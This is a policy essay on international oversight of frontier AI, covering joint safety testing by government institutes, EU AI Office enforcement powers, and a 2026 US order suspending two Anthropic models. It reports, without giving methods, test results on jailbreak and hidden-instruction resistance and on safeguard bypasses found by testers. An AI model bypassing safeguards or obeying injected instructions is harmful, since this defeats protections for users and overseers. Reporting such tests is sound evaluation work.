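### A network for comparing tests

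A standard that requires a company to test its model for dangerous abilities has little value if two competent testers get different results. Governments have been working on this problem through a network they launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its ten members, which do not include China, are government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

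The International Network of AI Safety Institutes shares methods but does not decide whether models are released. Its founding statement (2024) calls it a forum for technical expertise and sets out plans for research, testing, guidance and inclusion, each qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". A government that wants to block a model has to use its own powers. Strictly speaking, the members have delegated nothing to the network. They cooperate through an informal body, and each can ignore the others' findings.

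Members have run three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of the three tests | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual exam |
| Second, 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Requests involving crime, privacy or intellectual property, and attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Third, 2025 | Two models as agents and two in hacking tests, all unnamed | 9, for the fraud and leakage tests | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, cybersecurity |

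The mathematics test in the first exercise was easy for the model, which made it useful for comparing the testers. Singapore's institute scored the model at 89.9%, Britain's at 94.8% and America's at 96.4%. The institutes exchanged code and logs, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted answers and how long they let the model's responses run. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

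The reading test scores were harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake. The British score was 73.3, the Singaporean 77.5 and the American 82.7. The American team had spent more time refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step. Its score was closer to the best the model could do, while the other two were closer to what a casual user might get. If the legal pass mark were 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the other two.

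For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and native speakers judged the answers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against attempts to bypass them. They also used another AI model as a judge, whose ratings differed from the human judges' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers. It often rated harmful answers as acceptable because they opened with a warning.

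Translation alone did not make the questions equivalent. One prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team noted that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt could no longer test for infringement there. A shared test may need different correct answers in different countries, which is an argument for having many countries write it.

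The third exercise tested two agents on 156 tasks in each language. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. The two models in the second exercise had averaged 85% and 74%, though the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Agents were sometimes better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material when they worked in Farsi, but the Canadian team concluded that this was often because they failed to operate the tools. The team expected agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

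The hacking tests had simpler problems. One task gave the agents the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues also contradict themselves on which of the two models did worse when the testers made its output more random, naming one in the detailed analysis and the other in the summary, which suggests that test reports need checking as well as the tests themselves.

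By February 2026 the members had agreed on some general principles, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test, publish enough for others to repeat it, report their uncertainty and consider different languages. The members had not agreed on how to test whole AI systems as opposed to models, or on how much information evaluators should share. In July they completed their first guidance document, which covers how outside evaluators should choose tests, make results comparable, get a model to perform at its best and keep proper logs.

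### What the institutes keep to themselves

The United States co-led the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third, although the third used American software for some of its hacking tests. It remains a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American participation is aimed at practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

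Sharing also becomes more selective as the subject becomes more dangerous. The joint exercises relied mainly on public tests. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's institute has argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. In October 2026 Scale AI, a partner of the American institute, released results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that could have peaceful or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale keeps the questions private.

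This fits the idea that potential for violence discourages cooperation, but part of the secrecy has a simpler explanation. Scale held back the questions so that models could not memorise the answers, and that reason applies even to tests on harmless subjects such as spelling. Canada's concern about misuse is better evidence, though it is about criminals and terrorists at least as much as rival states.

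### Three years is a long time in AI

At the pace of progress that the UN panel cited, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow between 35-fold and 500-fold during a 36-month standards project. AI would therefore be much more capable when members voted on the final text than when experts agreed on the proposal.

A requirement to put someone in charge of AI risks, or to record incidents, should stay useful through several generations of models, but a test of whether a model can write malicious software may not last even one. That difference probably helps explain why both ISO/IEC 42001 and the first harmonised standard under the AI Act are about management. They could set out how a company should organise its checks without settling how well a model must perform on them.

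Test methods need a faster process, and the network is somewhat faster. It published its guidance 20 months after its launch, without putting drafts to a vote in dozens of countries. But it saved time partly by keeping its guidance non-binding and its membership narrow. It is also still catching up, as companies were already selling agents around the world when its members planned to give agents particular attention in their next round of guidance.

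Meanwhile, demand for agreed methods is growing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 leading American AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, who had no uniform rules to follow and often had less power than the companies they assessed. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, told NPR that testing becomes less accurate as testers move from single models to groups of agents, and summed it up as "a mess". An auditor hired this year will have to choose a method without waiting for a 2029 standard, and the company being audited may well have helped design that method.

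## Binding oversight of models: the EU's AI Office

Unlike standards committees and testing networks, the European Commission can compel companies to act. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the EU's 27 member states gave the Commission exclusive power to enforce them. It can demand a developer's documents, test its model, fine it, and order it to take the model off the European market. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

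The Commission is the EU's executive, and its members may not take instructions from national governments. Its AI Office, a department with its own technical staff, does most of the work of overseeing AI models.

### Which models the rules cover

The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained software underneath a chatbot, and a system is the product people use. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Its examples include help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that escapes human control.

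*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets out the legal test. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A machine performing a billion billion of these every second would need about 116 days to reach that total. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts.

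Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends, but it is crude because better algorithms let developers get more from the same number of operations. The Act therefore lets the Commission change the threshold. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending law also known as the Digital Omnibus, lets either body block a change within three months or revoke the Commission's power. The Council consists of ministers from the member states, so governments kept a collective veto over changes to who falls under the strictest rules.

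### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives developers of models with systemic risk four duties:

- They must evaluate the model.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use.
- They must report serious incidents, and possible remedies, to the AI Office without undue delay.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

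Two competent companies could read these duties very differently. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is meant to narrow the range of interpretations. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers and others, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Until a harmonised standard exists, developers may use the Code to show that they comply.

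Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are mandatory. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Christoph, and Meta is the most prominent developer to have refused. A company that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

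### From a request for documents to a recall

The Act gives the Commission powers over models in three steps, and the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before any of them.

*Article 91* lets the European Commission start by requesting documents and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and the developer has to answer. If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the Office test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office can ask for access to the source code. It must first consult the European AI Board, where the member states sit, but it does not need the Board's consent.

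The last step is to request changes. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, these range from better safeguards to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that refuses can be fined. The maximum fine in the European Commission's *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that withholds information or denies access to a model. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

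The Commission has to show a developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel the fine, reduce it or increase it. If the developer still won't pay, the Commission has no bailiffs of its own, so national authorities collect the money under their own civil procedures.

### What national authorities kept

Overseeing models is only one part of enforcing the AI Act. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, calls the whole arrangement a hybrid because the Commission and the member states share the work.

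| Subject | Who enforces the Act |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| Systems whose developer, or another company in its group, also made the underlying model | The AI Office, with exceptions |
| Systems in the largest online platforms and search engines | The AI Office |
| Most other systems | National authorities |
| Systems that EU institutions use | The European Data Protection Supervisor |
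| Systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Nobody, because the Act does not apply |

The exceptions in the second row leave national authorities in charge of AI in critical infrastructure, courts, policing and border control. Those areas are close to the state's core coercive powers, as the urgency-and-violence account would predict. But national authorities also kept AI in lifts, medical devices and certain financial services, which involve no military secrets. The European Parliament and Council justify the exceptions on the more mundane ground that specialised supervisors already exist in some of these sectors.

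The Office has the power to inspect companies over the systems it supervises. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the use of force is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not ask whether the inspection was needed. Only the Court of Justice can decide whether the Office's decision was lawful.

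That is a large concession by the member states, but its effect on the oversight of models is limited. Articles 91 to 93 give no right to enter a model developer's offices, and many of the leading developers do their main work in the United States, where EU officials could not force entry even if the articles allowed it.

### What the Office has done with its powers

The duties on model developers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them followed a year later. In between, the Office held technical talks with developers about how they assess and reduce risk, which it planned to continue afterwards. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the talks remain the "first tool of choice", and the Office may use its formal powers when they are not enough.

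The AI Office made its first formal requests for information within about three weeks of its enforcement powers taking effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor models already on the market. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal talks.

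The AI Office sent requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, links the requests to incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations, though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Both companies had already disclosed some documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient. The Office could ask for more, which is a small but real difference from the UN's scientific panel, which has to rely on whatever companies choose to publish.

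The Commission also began to talk about recalling models, its strongest power. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026), its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. But by early December the Office had not publicly gone beyond requests for information. That is slow compared with the pace of AI, though not by the standards of EU enforcement. When the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year.

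Capacity may limit the Office more than law does. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in September the Commission was still building secure environments to test advanced models itself, so it had the right to evaluate frontier models before its facilities were ready. The unit for models with systemic risk is small, and few outside experts are qualified to help. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus promises the Office adequate resources, but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure. Member states help set that budget, so they can weaken the Office without changing its legal powers.

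### Why member states delegated so much

The EU already had most of the institutions it needed to oversee AI models. It had an executive used to investigating companies, a court that could overrule that executive, and a legislature that could write binding law without a new treaty. The member states did not need to negotiate who would judge disputes over AI, because the Court of Justice had been judging disputes over European law since the 1950s.

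Member states had also pooled the power to legislate. The AI Act rests partly on Article 114 of the EU's founding treaty, which covers laws for the single market. Parliament and the Council pass such laws together, and the Council needs only a qualified majority. Parliament adopted the 2026 amendments by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

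Governments had a practical reason to use this machinery, because twenty-seven separate regimes for the same model would have split the single market. The EU also had recent experience with the GDPR, its data protection law, which national authorities enforce. Critics complain that some of these authorities are short of money and apply the law inconsistently. Giving the Commission sole charge of models avoids that problem.

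It also helped that the Act treats AI largely as a matter of product safety, using terms such as recall, withdrawal and market surveillance from EU law on toys and machinery. A minister who would have refused to give Brussels a say over a strategic technology could more easily agree to more rules about unsafe products.

Finally, most member states had little to lose. Few of them had a company that trained frontier models, so they were mainly delegating power over other countries' companies. France, the home of Mistral AI, had more at stake. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in asking for self-regulation of these models instead of binding rules, though all three later accepted the final text. Member states also gained bargaining power by cooperating, since the EU can threaten a large American developer with the loss of its market, which Estonia or Portugal could hardly do alone.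 In the earlier formula's terms, the gain from cooperation (b) was large and the potential loss from a partner's cheating (L) was modest.

### Foreign developers and American pressure

The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An American or Chinese developer that does so must comply even though its government never agreed to the rules. From the US government's perspective, this looks more like unilateral action by a bloc of 27 states than delegation.

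The AI Office's power over a developer depends on how much the developer wants to sell in Europe. A company can avoid most of the rules by keeping a model out of the EU, but Europeans would still be exposed to an accident or attack that starts elsewhere. Withdrawing is expensive, however, and the large developers that signed the Code evidently preferred to stay.

The American government has objected to European technology rules. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. Europe depends on American chips, so the threat to limit exports was serious.

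This pressure has had little visible effect on the rules for models. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk systems but kept the August 2026 date for models, and it gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. The Commission also fined Google a total of €890 million in July 2026 under a different digital law, as etailment notes. Pressure may still influence how the Office uses its discretion. Its preference for talks over penalties may reflect a wish to avoid a trade dispute, but it could also result from a shortage of staff.

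Other governments may benefit from what the Office learns. Article 78(5), in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that adequately protects it. A country that cannot demand a developer's test results could in principle see results that the EU had demanded. The article permits such exchanges but does not require them, and it covers only regulatory authorities, which excludes the UN panel. Sharing may also worry developers, since each additional regulator that receives their secrets could leak them.

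### Where member states stopped

The Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows, it also exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. Because of the word "exclusively", a developer that sells a model to the public must still follow the model rules if it also sells the model to an army, though the army's own system may be exempt.

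With this exclusion, the 27 member states delegated oversight of commercial models but refused to delegate anything on military ones, even though the same Commission and court were available for both. Potential for violence can explain why they treated the two differently, which institutions alone cannot.

The states seem to have drawn this line only partly with AI in mind. The EU treaty had long reserved national security to each member state, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* cites that provision as a reason for the exclusion. But the states seem to have done more than copy the treaty, since negotiators settled the wording late in the talks. Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, argues that the wording is hard to reconcile with earlier EU case law and that a future court ruling might narrow it. It also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security,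 which EU law does cover. A government that feared an imminent attack could probably use that ambiguity to act alone.

However, the potential for violence did not prevent delegation in every case. The AI Office supervises how developers handle the risk that their models help someone build a biological weapon, which could kill far more people than most military uses of AI. Member states were willing to delegate this because the danger came from companies and their customers. Agreeing did not require any state to give up a weapon or trust a rival with one. The account therefore fits the EU better if violence means harm from a partner's betrayal than if it means physical harm of any kind.

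Prior institutions explain more when the EU is compared with other groups. Many of the countries that voted for the UN panel also lack frontier developers and would gain from joint power over foreign ones, but they delegated only the job of summarising research. The ten members of the testing network, including the EU, delegated nothing. Neither group had a common court or a single market to build on. The comparison is rough because UN members also disagree far more about politics and human rights than EU members do, but it suggests that a low risk of betrayal is not enough by itself to produce binding oversight.

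The AI Office is a weaker test of whether delegated oversight can work quickly. On paper the Commission could move fast, because Article 93 sets no waiting period before a recall request and the dialogue beforehand is optional. Fining a provider that doesn't comply takes longer, because the Commission must first share its preliminary findings and let the provider reply. When a national authority asks the Office to act against an AI system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

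## Model release: the US order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for all users worldwide that evening. The government lifted the order 18 days later. No international body took part in either decision. The EU could not order any company to recall a model until about seven weeks after the US order.

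American officials treated the matter as both urgent and dangerous. States should be most likely to act alone in such cases, and the United States did, though it also had other reasons to.

### A restricted model and a public one

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Because this ability could help a criminal break into a bank's systems as well as help the bank repair them, Anthropic gave the model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, so that they could fix their own weaknesses. It called this programme Project Glasswing, and hoped to offer similar abilities to all its customers once its safeguards were strong enough.

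US policy at the time relied on companies to cooperate. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, until companies lobbied against it (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licences (Axios, *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026).

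On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one new model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards passed requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went only to Glasswing members. The US government and the UK AI Security Institute had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic disclosed at launch that the institute had made some progress towards a general way to bypass them.

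### The order and the shutdown

Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. According to the passage reproduced in News Times (2026), the company had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before it supplied either model to any other country or to any foreign person anywhere. That included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Formally this was a licence requirement and not a ban, but it took effect at once and the company had no licence.

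Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The order was prompted by Amazon researchers' report of a way to bypass one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern. It argued that such a narrow finding could not justify recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same test would stop nearly every new release in the industry. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

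Company staff and officials spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence. Anthropic trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on the list was American. On 30 June he removed the controls on both models.

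| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Glasswing members |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Listed US organisations, with more to follow |

In return, Anthropic accepted Lutnick's conditions. It had to search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious activity it found, and contribute to standards for later models (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. It made no such promises to other governments.

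The government also sought to limit an OpenAI release, but without an export order. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and that it had told the government who they were.

### How allies found out

The letter arrived at 10:21 p.m. London time (11:21 p.m. in Paris). There is no public sign that the US government had warned or consulted any ally, and foreign politicians were soon reacting to the company's announcement. The order was most awkward for the EU. Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access within days.

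The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said that the most capable models now mattered for drones and cybersecurity, and that British national security had become "a question of our AI capability". TechYes observed that he apparently avoided mentioning Anthropic or the United States directly.

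Philippe Baptiste, France's research minister, warned at the VivaTech conference that an American "kill switch" threatened progress in mathematics and advanced science (IO+, *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe*, 2026). Benjamin Haddad, its minister for Europe, said that Europe could not settle for being a market for technology that others design and control (Rennolds, *'Wake-up call'*, 2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when essential services depend on one supplier.

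These politicians objected to losing access and to depending on the United States. They concluded that their countries needed their own models, or at least more than one foreign supplier. Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the order gave the fund's supporters a better argument. None of this was a demand for an international body to decide which models are safe to release.

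### What the G7 offered

G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Several of them raised access to American models with US representatives, mainly Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Sources told Reuters that the talks covered a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies (Arab News, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*).

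Such a scheme would involve little delegation, because the United States would decide whom to trust and could presumably change its mind, as Lutnick reserved the right to do with his own list. An ally would get earlier access but no vote on these decisions.

The leaders issued nine joint statements, on subjects from Ebola to migrant smuggling, but none was mainly about frontier AI. In their statement on economic growth, they asked finance ministers and central bank governors to work on the subject. *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026) describes the task as assessing how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. This is fact-finding, the function states had already given the UN panel.

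At his closing press conference, the French president described a more ambitious plan, in which a group of democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share findings about cybersecurity (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). Ministers were to finish the work in September. Macron agreed with the US government that such models must not reach authoritarian regimes, but said the answer could not be "a lack of cooperation between democracies". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Both leaders accepted that somebody should restrict access, but they did not want to lose access themselves.

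It is hard to tell whether their lobbying worked. The first easing of the controls, nine days after the summit, helped only American organisations. The second helped everyone, which insiders had expected because they thought Trump would sooner lift the controls worldwide than negotiate exemptions country by country.

Neither the UN's scientific panel nor its Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva the week after Fable 5 returned, had the authority to question or reverse the order.

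### How allied agencies get access

The shutdown mattered most to agencies that defend other countries' networks. A defender without Mythos may take longer to find a flaw than an attacker with a comparable tool. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the order for this reason, and more than 100 had signed within a week, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

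An allied agency that wanted Mythos 5 had to deal with Anthropic, which consulted the US government about each expansion of access. After Lutnick lifted the controls, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply foreign partners, but it was still coordinating with the government over when to admit them. On 2 July, Chatham House could only presume that the EU would get its access back.

In August the interior and security ministers of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models" (Five Country Ministerial (2026)). These countries already share intelligence, so they are probably better placed than any other group to agree on who may use a dangerous model. Yet they did not set up a body to carry out their promise.

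### Why a private letter is so fast

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls, normally publishes lists of goods that need a licence. With an "is informed" letter, it can instead tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The company has to comply as soon as it receives the letter.

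The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter does not need their formal approval and that this one did not go through an interagency review (S&P Global (2026)). If the government does not have to consult its own departments, it is unlikely to wait for Canada or the EU.

Lutnick cited two powers. The first, granted by Congress, lets the department put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, in the department's own regulations, lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. He applied both worldwide, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented, since the second power concerns particular countries such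 as China and Russia.

Using a model also may not count as exporting it. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, and never receives the model itself. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests the bureau did not already have it.

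The government's best reply is probably that access can give away some of what the developer wanted to protect, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument and finds it weak. Under the same rules, showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code inside the United States is not an export, even though an expert could work backwards from that code to the original source code.

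A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. By then the models had been offline for 11 days, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even if the courts accept that argument, the letter will already have taken the models offline.

Only the United States could have issued the order, because Anthropic is an American company and US officials can order it to stop serving users in any country. Britain can ban a model in Britain, and since August the EU has been able to order a model's withdrawal from the European market. But neither can make Anthropic keep serving a foreign hospital when the US government forbids it. China has similar power over Chinese developers, at least until they publish a model for anyone to download.

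### What Washington did next

The voluntary scheme looked less voluntary after the June episode. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. A company that shares its model early may still face restrictions, as OpenAI's experience suggests, but one that refuses has more reason to expect them.

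On 29 September leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work before there is an agreed minimum to audit against.

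Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | It contains no binding federal safety standards |
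| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | An advanced model would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions |

Of the three proposals, Schiff's bill would change the timing of government action most, because the government would have to approve a model before its release. Commerce let Fable 5 onto the market and acted three days later, when people around the world had begun to rely on it. With prior approval, foreign users might wait longer for a model but would be less likely to lose it in the middle of a project. All three proposals would make American control more predictable without giving other countries a share in it.

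### The case for national control

The easiest argument for the government is speed. As Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents it, officials who think a model could help foreign attackers have good reason to stop access first and examine the evidence afterwards. Users lose some weeks of work if the suspension was wrong, but a wrongful delay could let an attacker into a power grid, and restoring a safeguard later would not undo that.

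Secrecy is another advantage. A government may know from its spies which foreign service is trying to obtain a model, but be unable to tell a large group of states without revealing how it knows. Secrecy can also hide a weak case. Kessler said the department had relied on its own evaluation of the risk and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Anthropic, however, found in its tests that several less capable models could reproduce what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's own AI centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing the government's evidence.

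National governments also have to answer for their decisions. Members of the House questioned the legal basis of the order on 18 June, and Kessler later had to defend it in person. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on his committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules for everyone. This accountability was real, but it came after the order was issued, and most of it was available only to Americans and not, for example, to a French laboratory that lost its tools and had no representative on the committee.

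### The case for shared control

The US government was not accountable to most of the people its order harmed. A government in that position may restrict too much, because people who rely on disrupted hospitals abroad can't vote in its elections. It may also restrict too little if its country earns a great deal from AI companies, since it then has reason to tolerate a release whose risks fall largely abroad. Critics of the June order stressed the danger of restricting too much, but Britain or Kenya might one day have more to fear from the US restricting too little.

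Open-weight models are a harder problem because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them without the developer's help. Anthropic says that several models matched Fable 5 on the reported findings, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that remained freely available throughout the shutdown. If Anthropic is right, the order took a tool away from defenders in allied countries and left attackers with a free substitute. The order would still make sense if officials were worried about what else Fable 5 could do without its safeguards.

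But a shared body would need China as a member to solve this problem, and even China cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. So states would have to agree on pre-release tests for open-weight models. They have more time for that than for an emergency shutdown, but they would have to trust a rival to keep its own companies' models off the internet.

### How far urgency and violence explain the order

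At first sight, the explanation fits the order. Officials feared that a hostile military would use the models, believed they had little time, and acted without consulting anyone.

The US government also opposed the UN's scientific panel, so its refusal to share control of a cyber weapon is weaker evidence than it seems about which tasks states can delegate. American control over the companies may explain both positions, since a state that can shut off a model by sending the company a letter gains little from asking others to help.

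Domestic politics may also have contributed. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, used the June order to remind people that his department had already thrown Anthropic out. But OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, also had to limit a release that month, so the dispute is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

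The treatment of allies is also difficult to explain by fear of betrayal alone. Lutnick said he was worried about China and Russia, but his order also covered Britain, whose own institute had helped to test Fable 5. He may have thought that the model could be diverted from any foreign country. But when he first eased the controls, he gave access to American organisations but not to allies.

The decision to suspend a model has to be made in an evening, so urgency is a good reason for the United States to have acted alone on 12 June. It is a much weaker reason for acting alone over the next 18 days, because restoring a model is a separate decision that can take longer. Once the models were offline, British or Canadian testers could have examined the same evidence without delaying anything.

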